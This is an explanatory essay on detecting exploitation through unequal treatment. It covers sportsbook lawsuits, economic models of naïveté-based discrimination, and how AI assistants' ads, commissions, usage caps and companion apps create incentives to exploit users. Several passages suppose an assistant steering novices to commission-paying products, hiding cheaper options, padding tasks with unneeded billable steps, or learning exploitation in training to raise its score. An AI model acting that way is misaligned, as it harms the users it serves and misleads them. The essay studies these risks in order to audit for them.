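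One day before Sage and Thompson filed their complaint, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed DraftKings from a similar case, *Macek v. DraftKings*. Edelstein (2026) reports in *One Sportsbook Lawsuit Involving DraftKings Tossed, Another Gets Filed* that Judge Joseph Leeson found the company had no duty to protect the plaintiffs from overspending or becoming addicted. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had not decided the question, so Leeson had to predict how it would rule. He also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs' trust in their hosts had created a special legal duty, writing that they had described, at most, ordinary commercial dealings.

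A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Leeson's ruling means that, in his view, even the behavior the plaintiffs described would not make DraftKings liable under Pennsylvania law, but it doesn't establish that the hosts behaved well.

English courts have reached a similar result. Park's *Court dismisses appeal against Betfair* reports that in December 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by Lee Gibson, who had lost about £1.48 million on Betfair. He was challenging a ruling that gambling operators owe their customers no duty of care.

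Sage and Thompson instead argue that the apps are "unreasonably dangerous" products, designed to encourage compulsive use. That argument may help them avoid the question on which *Macek* failed, but they still have to persuade a court to treat a betting app as a defective product.

### RTM v Bonne Terre

RTM relied on data protection law instead. Bonne Terre Limited, the first defendant, is one of the two companies behind Sky. British law requires a company to get a person's consent before using most cookies or sending unsolicited marketing emails. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

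According to Sky's records, RTM had agreed to nearly everything. He clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. The records also showed that he chose to receive marketing that July, two days before Sky's emails began, and that in April 2018 he ticked boxes confirming he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice. RTM remembered almost none of this and believed he had turned marketing off.

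On January 23, 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that Sky's profiling of RTM and marketing to him had been unlawful, though she called the decision a fine balance. She treated a ticked box as evidence of consent that a customer could rebut. If he challenged it, the company had to show that he in particular had understood and wanted what he was agreeing to, or had freely chosen not to find out. She accepted that the 2018 procedure would be good enough for most customers. But RTM had been gambling compulsively and may have given the choices only as much attention as he needed to continue gambling.

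The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling on April 21, 2026. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that consent is an outward act. Under this test, a court should look at what the customer did, what the company told him and whether the general relationship between them left him a real choice, without investigating his state of mind.

Warby's main worry was that no company could comply with the earlier test. Sky could design an excellent consent form and still break the law whenever an addicted customer used it, even if Sky had no way to know about the addiction. Shops that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would any company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had told him to. Warby also thought the test was too vague, because it measured the "quality" of consent without a clear threshold. Collins Rice had devised the test herself, so Sky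 had not had a fair chance to argue against it.

Sky and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had agreed that consent was an objective matter but accepted that a customer's addiction could be relevant if the company knew, or should have known, about it. The court rejected this compromise too, because what a company knows does not affect whether the customer consented.

But Warby suggested that a company might break a different rule, which requires it to use personal data fairly, if it used someone's data when it knew or should have known that his ability to choose was compromised. RTM had not argued this, so the court didn't decide it. At the trial, Sky's lawyer had conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its own "legitimate interests", a legal basis other than consent, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. Collins Rice had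 made no finding that Sky had such grounds.

If a later court adopts Warby's suggestion, a company's risk scores could become important evidence, because a sportsbook whose software rated a customer as probably addicted could hardly claim it had no way to know.

The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court and asked for further arguments about what the High Court should decide. It left open whether RTM's July 2017 agreement met the objective test and whether Sky's 2018 procedure generally produced valid consent. RTM's claims that Sky used his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles also remain undecided. He has since appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which granted permission in part on September 28, 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The court's summary lists the meaning of consent among the issues but does not specify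 which parts of the appeal may go ahead.

The Court of Appeal corrected the finding that Sky had used cookies to create the emails RTM complained about. It did not question the number of campaigns, the "high value" label or Sky's failure to stop marketing to him.

### What a risk score triggers

Sky had a system for stopping marketing to high-risk customers, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM, who was spending all his wages and borrowing. The High Court found that Sky had set the financial triggers so high that someone on his income could hardly have reached them, even by gambling everything he could earn or borrow.

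A fixed dollar threshold can miss customers who lose a large share of their income. If a company stopped sending offers to anyone who lost $5,000 in a month, a customer who earned $3,500 a month and lost all of it would still receive them, while a surgeon who earned $40,000 and lost $6,000 would not. Taylor and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gambling spending as a share of income, and they cite studies linking that share to gambling harm and higher mortality. But a sportsbook may not know a customer's income, and it can't see what he loses elsewhere.

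Sky's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm, Computer Weekly reports. The same record can support opposite decisions:

| What the records show | Possible marketing response | Possible protective response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually high activity on one game | Better offers for that game | A pause in offers and a call from trained staff |
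| Deposits that keep rising | VIP status and a host | A check on what the customer can afford |
| Regular gambling at 2 a.m. | An offer at 2 a.m. | No offers overnight |
| A sudden stop after heavy losses | A "win back" bonus | No contact |

RTM's case provides real examples of the first and last marketing responses. The company could use the same software to spot the pattern in each row, so an examiner who discovers that a company predicts addiction has learned little until she finds out how it treats customers with high scores.

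Spending alone is an imperfect warning sign of problem gambling. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of research, describes a Finnish survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending and 2.8% had a gambling problem. Among 10,000 such gamblers, 420 would be top spenders and 280 would have a gambling problem, but only about 125 would be in both groups. A company that stopped marketing to all the top spenders would miss more than half of the problem gamblers, and about 70% of the people it cut off would not have a gambling problem. Still, top spenders were about 18 times as likely as other gamblers to have one, which is enough to justify a closer look at a customer before sending a bonus.

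Operators say they take that closer look, and they offer deposit limits and self-exclusion. Even the complaints describe hosts asking customers about their budgets or suggesting breaks. When the Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Sky in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. Forrest and McHale cite a study by Philander and MacKay which concluded that online gambling was safer than gambling in person, perhaps because customers can track their spending and limit their deposits. Forrest and McHale caution that the question remains controversial.

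Even simple safeguards that require no prediction about customers can fail. In 2023 Britain's Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to people who had already excluded themselves from gambling, according to the Guardian.

It is much harder to tell how well the predictive systems work, because gambling companies seldom share account data with researchers. A better test than counting safety messages is whether a company stops marketing to people it has identified as at risk, and whether those people then lose less. By Fischer's account, DraftKings would have failed the first part of this test within a week.

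## Deciding when unequal treatment is exploitation

DraftKings sends credits to heavy losers, and a cinema sells cheap tickets to students. Both use what they know about customers to offer them different deals, but few people would call the student discount exploitation. An examiner needs a standard that explains why and also applies to AI assistants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. It adds that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in his opponent's defense, so the examiner still has to say what makes an advantage unfair. Economists have helped by studying the narrower question of when it does harm for a company to know more about its customers.

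### Ordinary price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices because they are willing to pay different amounts, although they cost the same to serve. Charging someone more because they cost more to serve is not price discrimination. Starks, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) use this definition in *Price discrimination in financial services*, a research note for the FCA, and give student cinema tickets as an example that most people accept.

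Suppose 100 adults would pay up to $15 to see a film, 50 students would pay up to $8, and the cinema has plenty of seats. If the cinema can set only one price, it earns the most by charging $15, which brings in $1,500 but keeps the students away. If it adds a $7 student ticket, it earns $1,850, the students see the film, and no adult pays more. Economists like price discrimination best when it brings in customers who would otherwise go without.

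Charging separate prices doesn't always bring in more customers. If there were 100 students instead of 50, the cinema's best single price would be $8, and everybody would come. Separate prices would then raise the adults' price to $15 without bringing in anyone new.

In both examples, people pay more because they value the film more. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) points out that customers' willingness to pay also depends on their mistakes. In one of its examples, a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee is worth $60 to a customer. She takes the card because she expects never to pay late, but she pays late twice and it costs her $100. Software can estimate how much she will pay without determining whether she likes the card more than other people do or understands it less.

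### The bank-account example

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, analyze what happens when a company can tell which customers make mistakes that profit the seller. They call these customers naive and the others sophisticated. Naïveté-based discrimination means giving customers different offers based on how likely they are to make such mistakes.

Their example is a bank with no competitors. It charges a maintenance fee for each account and an overdraft fee, *a*, for each dollar a customer overdraws. Running the accounts costs the bank nothing, and every customer values an account without overdrafts at $3. The amounts are chosen for easy arithmetic, not realism.

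Sophisticated customers overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars, because the convenience is sometimes worth the fee. Naive customers expect to do the same, but they accidentally overdraw by a further $2, for instance by mistiming a bill. These accidental overdrafts are worth nothing to them.

If overdrafts are free, the convenience is worth $2 and the whole account is worth $5. A fee discourages some useful overdrafts, which wastes *a*²/2. The fee itself only moves money from customers to the bank, so total welfare, meaning the customers' gains plus the bank's profit, is 5 − *a*²/2 per customer.

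The bank sets the maintenance fee as high as customers will accept. Naive customers think they will behave like sophisticated ones, so both groups accept the same fee, and the bank collects everything they believe the account is worth. It also collects 2*a* from each naive customer's accidental overdrafts. If a share α of customers is naive, its profit per customer is

5 − *a*²/2 + 2α*a*

This is highest when *a* = 2α, which makes total welfare 5 − 2α².

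If the bank can tell the two groups apart, it sets a price for each. Among sophisticated customers α is 0, so the bank gives them free overdrafts, and welfare is 5 per customer. Among naive customers α is 1, so it charges them $2. At that price they give up every useful overdraft and make only the accidental ones, and welfare is 3 per customer. Average welfare is 5(1 − α) + 3α, or 5 − 2α, where α is the naive share of all customers.

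If a quarter of customers are naive, their overdraft fee rises from $0.50 to $2, and total welfare falls from 4.875 to 4.5. The bank's profit rises by about 38 cents per customer. Each naive customer loses another $3, or 75 cents averaged over all customers, which is twice the loss in total welfare.

The result reverses if heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience. They would then knowingly pay up to $11 for an account with free overdrafts. A bank that could identify them would charge them that much and drop the overdraft fee for everyone. Heavy users would be worse off, but total welfare would rise, because nobody would give up a useful overdraft.

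The bank's records would show the same overdrafts whether customers overdrew by choice or by mistake, so an examiner can't identify a mistake from usage alone. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest looking at what the bank advertises. If heavy users valued overdrafts, the bank could sell them a plan with a higher monthly fee and cheaper overdrafts. If customers overdraw by very different amounts and the bank advertises no such plan, mistakes are the more likely explanation.

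### Why competition does not remove the harm

A rival bank could offer a lower overdraft fee, but naive customers would undervalue it because they don't expect to overdraw by accident. Banks compete on the maintenance fee instead. In a perfectly competitive market where a quarter of customers are naive, the overdraft fee stays at $0.50 and the maintenance fee falls to −$1, much like a bonus for opening an account.

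| | One offer for everyone | Separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare per customer | $4.875 | $4.50 |
| Naive customer's net benefit, no competition | −$1.00 | −$4.00 |
| Sophisticated customer's net benefit, no competition | $0 | $0 |
| Naive customer's net benefit, full competition | $4.125 | $3.00 |
| Sophisticated customer's net benefit, full competition | $5.125 | $5.00 |

Competition makes both groups better off than they would be with a single bank, but it doesn't prevent the loss from sorting them. Competing banks make no profit whether or not they sort customers. Separate offers even hurt sophisticated customers in a competitive market, because money from naive customers' mistakes had been funding part of the sophisticated customers' bonus.

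In other markets, sorting customers can be neutral or raise total welfare. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe phone plans with high charges for extra minutes. Sophisticated customers give up useful calls to avoid the charges, while naive customers keep calling and pay. A company that could identify everyone perfectly would let the sophisticated customers call freely, so no useful calls would be lost. With imperfect information, sorting can still lower welfare. In their neutral example, a car dealer sells useless extras such as rustproofing. Sophisticated buyers always refuse, so the dealer can offer the extras to everybody and gains nothing by knowing who is naive.

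These results don't rule out exploitation by the phone company or the dealer. Total welfare doesn't change when a dollar moves from a confused customer to the company, so it can't measure whether the company took the dollar unfairly. In each of these markets, if sorting by naïveté helps some people, it also hurts others.

Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of the practice is limited. They cite one study in which lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated populations. In another, credit card companies sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

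### Learning who is naive from usage

A company can often find out who is naive by watching its own customers. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2019) models companies that see which customers paid a hidden fee and expect them to pay it again. In the model, rivals don't have this information, which protects the companies' profits.

Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, half the customers are naive, and each naive customer pays $40 in hidden fees. The bank charges its sophisticated customers $100 and its naive customers $80, so with the hidden fees it makes $20 on each naive customer. A rival can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to offer everyone the same price. If it offers $85, it attracts only sophisticated customers and loses $15 on each. If it goes below $80, it attracts both groups but still loses money on average. In the full model, companies vary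 their prices unpredictably, but the average profit is the same.

The bank earns $10 per customer, half of what it collects in hidden fees. Its profit per customer is α(1 − α) times the hidden fee, where α is the share of customers who are naive, so profit is highest when half of them are. Sophisticated customers help the bank because they make it risky for rivals to poach its customers. An education campaign that reduced the naive share from 80% to 50% would therefore raise the bank's profit from $6.40 to $10 per customer.

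The naive customers in this example pay the lower advertised price, so an examiner who compared only advertised prices would conclude that the bank favors them. Paul's free credits could mislead her in the same way.

### Questions for an examiner

An examiner can ask four questions about any difference in treatment:

1. Would the user accept it if someone explained it, including how the company profits?
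2. Does the profit depend on a mistake?
3. Who bears the loss?
4. Does the company use what it knows about the user to help him or to extract money from him?

The FCA considers it fundamentally important whether a company discriminates openly or covertly, according to the law firm CMS's *Fair pricing in financial services*. A cinema can post its student discount on a sign, but a sportsbook would have trouble telling Paul, "We are sending you this credit because people who lose like you deposit more after they get one." Asking customers to tick a consent box is a poor substitute for explaining the practice. In follow-up work, Heidhues and Kőszegi found that requiring consent didn't help in their model, because naive customers don't foresee how the company will use their data and agree too easily.

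Customers can be mistaken about the price, the product or their own future behavior. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) describes a sophisticated customer as someone who anticipates temptation and chooses a contract that holds her to her plans. But some people foresee their losses and still can't stop, as in Kavita Fischer's case. An examiner should therefore also look for profits that depend on users breaking limits they set for themselves, such as a deposit limit or a place on a self-exclusion list.

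An examiner judging who bears the loss can draw on the FCA's *6 evidential questions to help assess concerns about fairness in price discrimination* (2018). The regulator is less concerned when the people who pay more are wealthy and short of time, and more concerned when they are poor or old. It is also more concerned when the harm falls on a very small minority than on a large group. A company's average results can hide harm to such a minority.

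The last question is necessary because the same knowledge can be used to help or exploit a user. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses AI to learn which products look better than they are. Users benefit if the misleading appeal fades quickly, but if it lasts, the platform can profit by showing them attractive products of low quality. Similarly, an assistant that has learned a user takes the first suggestion can start with either the best product or the one with the highest commission.

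Together, the questions give a working standard. Unequal treatment is exploitation when the service uses a trait of the user to profit from his mistake or loss of control, the treatment leaves him worse off, and he would object if he understood it. The standard doesn't require intent, so it also covers an assistant that learned to do this in training, where the profit may be only a higher score. A court may apply a different definition.

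By this standard, a sportsbook that cuts Nora's maximum bet is not exploiting her. She loses money because of the limit and objects to it, but the company is avoiding a cost and doesn't profit from a mistake she makes. She may still have a fair complaint if the company hid the limit until after she deposited. Paul's VIP treatment is exploitation if the company earns back what it spends on him because he misjudges how much he will lose or can't stop.

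### Hard cases

Suppose a travel assistant shows a rich user a $700 flight and a student a $300 one. If the $700 flight is nonstop and the rich user usually pays to avoid connections, the assistant has probably saved him time, and he would be happy to hear why it chose that flight. If the two flights are equally good for him and the assistant hid the cheaper one because it inferred that he was wealthy, its company profits from his ignorance. This still meets the standard for exploitation, though it is less urgent than most cases because he can afford the extra $400.

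An airline that openly charged one customer more than another for the same seat would be practicing ordinary price discrimination. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill considers it significantly more harmful to charge someone more for having a greater bias than for being richer or liking the product more.

Simpler answers usually help novices, but not when they leave out facts that matter to the decision. A beginner with $10,000 to invest might ask an assistant about two similar funds, one with a yearly fee of 0.1% and the other 1%. The assistant can avoid technical vocabulary and still say that one costs about $10 a year and the other $100. If it leaves out the fees to keep the answer short and recommends the more expensive fund, which pays the company a commission, the company profits from the beginner's lack of knowledge. An examiner can check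 whether the simple answer and the expert answer would lead to the same choice.

Companies can also vary quality to save money. Bar-Gill cites a report that the cable company CableOne boasted of giving worse service to customers with low credit scores. It isn't obvious that this exploits a mistake, but the customers bear the loss and would surely object, so an examiner should report it as unfair even if she doesn't call it exploitation.

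Someone in distress may get extra safeguards that she doesn't want. When the programmer asks at two in the morning whether to put her severance pay into a cryptocurrency, an assistant might explain the risk and suggest waiting until morning. She may resent being treated differently from a calm user, but the company gives up a possible commission, and she would probably approve the next day. The safeguard becomes a problem if it denies her information she needs, such as how to claim unemployment benefits. It becomes exploitation if the company also uses the label that triggers it to show her advertisements for expensive loans.

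Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and one customer's requests cost the company $60. Capping her use reflects the cost of serving her, so it isn't price discrimination under Starks and colleagues' definition. Bar-Gill also finds prices based on a seller's costs much less objectionable than prices based on willingness to pay. If the company advertised unlimited use, it misled her, and an examiner should say so. The examiner should be more suspicious of a cap that the company lifts for lonely users because they are likely to buy upgrades once they get attached to the assistant.

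### The objection that "naive" is paternalistic

An economist who calls a customer naive may just disapprove of what the customer wants. Some people overdraw their accounts because it is convenient, and some bet because they enjoy it and accept the cost. Balzer and Young cite a study of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that outsiders often assume borrowers misunderstand. The study found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future, while the rest were right on average.

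Naive customers can also learn. In Balzer and Young's model, customers put more effort into understanding a contract when a misunderstanding would cost them more, so a company that exploits its naive customers too harshly will have fewer of them.

The label can also be too crude. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein argue that algorithms are likely to help informed, unbiased consumers but can seriously harm others. CEME's review, *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, praises the clarity of this division but warns that it can hide important differences.

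"Naive" has a narrow meaning in these models. It describes a customer who wrongly predicts what she will do or pay. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a British government report which found that most people who used overdrafts had not expected to. An examiner can test for this by asking users what they expect to spend in the next month and then comparing their answers with the records. The examiner doesn't have to decide whether the spending is wise, and can call a user naive about one decision without calling her naive in general.

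Balzer and Young find that learning reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and that competition can deepen it. They also cite research on subscriptions, where each charge is so small that people don't find it worth checking whether they still want the service.

The payday study limits what an examiner can claim. If most experienced borrowers know what they will pay, a lender who profits from them is not profiting from a wrong forecast. Some may have no better way to pay the rent, a vulnerability these models don't capture. The examiner would then have to show that the lender singled them out for worse terms because they had no alternative, and she should describe the harm as taking advantage of poverty rather than naivety.

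## Finding where an assistant's revenue depends on who the user is

An examiner who suspects exploitation should first find out where it would be profitable. For each source of revenue, she can ask which users bring in the most, what the software can learn about them, and which decision the company could vary from user to user. Many companies have several sources. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists subscriptions, e-commerce, metered access for software developers and now advertising at OpenAI.

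| Source of revenue | Most profitable users | What the assistant can learn | What the company could vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | People likely to click and buy | Plans, worries, reactions to earlier ads | Which ads appear and how often |
| Sales commissions | People who take the first suggestion | Budget, hurry, knowledge of the product | The order and description of the options |
| Subscriptions | People who pay but seldom use the service | How often they use it, whether their work depends on it | Usage caps, quality of the model, upgrade offers |
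| Pay per use | People who don't check the bill | Whether they question long answers or extra steps | Length of answers, number of steps |
| Time in companion apps | People who stay for hours and buy extras | Loneliness, breakups, sleeping hours | Reminders, paid features, how a character says goodbye |

A company may not act on these incentives. Only advertising has much of a public record so far, and most of that record is about ChatGPT.

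### How ChatGPT selects an ad

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and has since expanded them to other countries (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). They appear on the Free plan and on Go, which Willison (2026) lists at $8 a month in the US. The more expensive Plus, Pro and Business plans have no ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads are labeled and usually appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes.

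*ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a preliminary American study of 50,000 prompts, in which ads appeared with 25% to 30% of the commercial ones. In *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were*, OpenAI told AdExchanger that it shows ads only when relevant, not at a set frequency. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for personal conversations may see no ads.

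To place an ad, a company describes the conversations it wants to reach. Cox's publication, 404 Media, bought two ads as a test and asked for people discussing privacy or current technology. OpenAI then uses a custom language model to work out from several messages what a user wants and to run an auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

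*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the sale of ads as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a common version, the company running the auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a mattress company bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, for a score of 1.8, and a bank bids $3 with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 1.2. The mattress company wins and pays about $1.33 a click, the price at which its score would equal the bank's. The better the company running the auction is at predicting who will respond, the more weight it can give to that prediction.

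OpenAI selects ads partly by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads, according to its launch announcement, quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026). If a user turns personalization off, OpenAI relies on the current conversation, according to its help page. The page also states that personalized ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an August notice under which users must opt in before personalization begins. An examiner therefore has to record each test account's country and settings, or she may mistake a regional rule for unequal treatment.

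OpenAI can also learn what users do outside the chat. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT install OpenAI's code on their own websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, tested the code on a phone and found that it sends OpenAI data about the pages a person views, along with an identifier tied to that person's ChatGPT account. Buchodi observed versions of the code belonging to 936 advertisers. The test shows that OpenAI can link a person's browsing to their account, but not that it uses the link to choose their ads.

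OpenAI may have to target ads more precisely to keep its ad prices up. Rijo (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. The one account whose price he knew paid $1.72 per click. If a message costs OpenAI one cent to answer, a fall from $1.72 to $0.26 would cut the number of messages each click pays for from 172 to 26. OpenAI can avoid such a fall if it gets better at finding people who will buy, and an obvious way to find them is to use what they tell the assistant.

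According to Qiu and Mei, as of May 2026, Microsoft placed ads below Copilot's answers and used the whole conversation to select them. Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would remain ad-free. Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads on its other platforms. An examiner who watched only the chat window would miss those ads.

### Uploaded customer lists

Advertisers can also upload a list of their customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that an advertiser can then show a campaign only to people on the list, exclude them from it, or change how much it bids for them.

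Advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to show ads only to the people on a list or to change the bids. Cox describes the minimum as 25,000 entries, but entries that match nobody don't count, so the uploaded file usually has to be longer. Advertisers can use a list with fewer matches only to exclude people. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's page, from July 2026, they could not use it for that either.

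The bid adjustment looks a lot like a sportsbook's stake factor. The advertiser picks a multiplier between 0.1 and 10, and OpenAI suggests 2 for "high-value customers" and 0.5 for "lower-priority audiences". A clothing shop that normally bids up to $1.50 a click could bid up to $15 for customers who buy compulsively and $0.15 for those who wait for sales. It could also exclude bargain hunters, even if its list of them had only 300 people.

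No public evidence shows that an advertiser has done this, and OpenAI tells advertisers to review its data-use requirements before they upload a list. But in a case like this, an examiner shouldn't expect to find all the evidence at one company. A sportsbook identifies its own skilled and vulnerable customers, whereas here the shop would decide who belongs on the list, and OpenAI would receive their contact details but not the reason they were chosen. OpenAI also deletes the uploaded file, usually within 24 hours, so the examiner may have to ask the shop.

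Many more companies can now use these tools. OpenAI removed its minimum advertising budget, which was at least $200,000 at launch, when it opened ad buying to all American businesses on May 5, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands* (2026). A small lender that few people have heard of has less reputation to lose than a national retailer.

### Minors and sensitive topics

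OpenAI says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age information in the account and, where available, on software that predicts age. A 15-year-old whom the software misclassifies as an adult could therefore see ads.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promised at launch to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can reliably recognize a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. If the programmer who lost her job asks for a cheap laptop and mentions that she hasn't slept for a week, her request is about shopping, but the detail about sleep may be a sign of distress.

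Money trouble is an even harder case because conversations about debt are both sensitive and commercially valuable. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical free chatbot that used intimate conversations to select ads. They worried that it would show casino promotions to people who disclosed gambling problems and steer people who discussed debt toward predatory loans. They had not observed such ads.

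OpenAI has separate rules about which companies may advertise, and they have been changing quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was allowing some health and finance ads, after four rule changes since March. A rule that keeps ads out of conversations about mental health would not necessarily stop a lender's ad from appearing when a user with debts asks about moving to a cheaper apartment. An examiner should save dated copies of both sets of rules so that she can judge each ad by the rules in force when it appeared.

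### Who sees the ads

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published the first detailed study of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. Three of them then wrote for the Brookings Institution about who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). The researchers used neighborhood data to create 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, using 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

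Accounts that represented poorer neighborhoods were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. If that pattern holds across a $50,000 gap, the odds are about 2.7 times as high in the poorer neighborhood (1 ÷ 0.98⁵⁰). Because 0.98 is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.5. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

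The study could not explain why the number of ads differed by income. Advertisers might have aimed at certain areas, the advertising system might have valued the accounts differently, or the conversations themselves might have differed. The result also doesn't meet the standard for exploitation on its own. Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, and a person who sees more of them isn't necessarily worse off. To show exploitation, an examiner would need to know what the extra ads were selling and whether they led people into bad purchases. The accounts represented income and race, not addiction or distress, so the study can't show how ChatGPT's ads respond when a user discloses either of those problems.

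Among real users, the gap may well be wider, because people with more money can pay to avoid ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes an advertiser that had trouble reaching expert customers because heavy users of AI tend to buy plans without ads. OpenAI doesn't have to identify the experts for this to happen, since those who buy these plans stop seeing ads and advertisers reach only the remaining users.

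### Sales commissions

An assistant that earns a commission has a reason to recommend one product over another, even when both cost the buyer the same. Several companies have added shopping features that could support commissions. Qiu and Mei list checkout tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, although Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

Qiu and Mei also give a definition that an examiner can use. They measure commercial influence as the difference a commercial intervention makes to the probability that the assistant recommends a product:

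influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

Influence compares two probabilities for the same user in the same situation, so it can differ from person to person. Suppose an assistant would recommend a laptop to 20% of both experts and novices if it earned no commission. With a commission, it recommends the laptop to 25% of experts and 60% of novices. The influence is 5 percentage points for experts and 40 for novices. If half the users are novices, the average is 22.5 points, and an examiner who reported only the average would miss the unequal treatment.

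Influence is easiest to find when an assistant names a product. Qiu and Mei distinguish naming a product from influencing how an answer frames a type of product, what the user does next, and what the user comes to want. An assistant might tell a novice that extended warranties give "peace of mind" and tell an expert how seldom people claim on them. Neither answer mentions a brand, so a search for sponsored names would find nothing.

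Skilled users can protect themselves from sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated such recommendations in 12 language models.

### Heavy users on flat-rate plans

Subscriptions come closest to creating the problem that sportsbooks have with winning bettors. The advertising agency PMG (2026) points out that when an assistant is free or charges a flat fee, heavier use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

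Suppose 1,000 people each pay $20 a month. Answering 950 of them costs the company $8 each, and answering the other 50 costs $150 each. The company takes in $20,000, spends $15,100 and keeps $4,900. If it caps its spending on each of the 50 heavy users at $40, its total spending falls to $9,600 and it keeps $10,400, more than doubling its profit by restricting 5% of its customers. It could do the same by switching them to a cheaper model after a certain amount of use.

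OpenAI has connected advertising with usage limits in its own announcements. In January 2026 it said that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits", in a passage Willison quotes. When the ads launched, people on the Free plan could refuse them in exchange for fewer daily messages, which is consistent with ads paying for the extra messages. Advertising also means that OpenAI can earn money from heavy users who previously only cost it money, because it can show them more ads.

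But this limit depends on a choice the company offers to everyone on the plan. There is no public evidence that any AI company sets an individual's usage cap according to skill. Heavy use is also a poor measure of skill. A programmer who runs an assistant all day and a lonely person who talks to it all night may both be expensive to serve. A skilled user may cost less than average, because she gets what she needs from a single, well-written request.

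An examiner can check for individual limits by comparing people on the same plan who have used the assistant equally. If their caps differ, the company must be basing them on something other than plan or usage, though this could be a harmless random trial. A switch to a cheaper model is harder to spot than a cap because the user still gets an answer. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) looks at how response quality differs between free and paid versions of a model. The examiner should rule out the plan before attributing a worse answer to a user's personal traits.

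The most profitable subscribers pay every month and hardly use the service. The company has no reason to limit their use, but it has a reason not to remind them that they are still paying. It could also study which users depend on the assistant for work and offer discounts only to those who seem ready to leave.

### Pay per use and companion apps

Charging for each use removes the problem of heavy users, since they pay for what they cost, but it creates another because the assistant's behavior affects the bill. Suppose an assistant charges $0.10 per step and takes 30 steps on a task that needs five. The user pays $3 instead of $0.50. A programmer might notice the extra steps and set a limit, but a novice may assume the task was difficult. An examiner can give both users the same task and compare how many steps the assistant takes for each.

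A companion app, which lets people talk to an artificial friend or partner, can earn money from subscriptions, ads or paid extras. All three may grow with the time people spend on it. The most profitable users could be those with nobody else to talk to, and they may mention this in conversation, so the app doesn't have to infer it from purchases. The company could vary how often the companion sends messages, whether it encourages a user to go to bed, and which intimate moments require payment.

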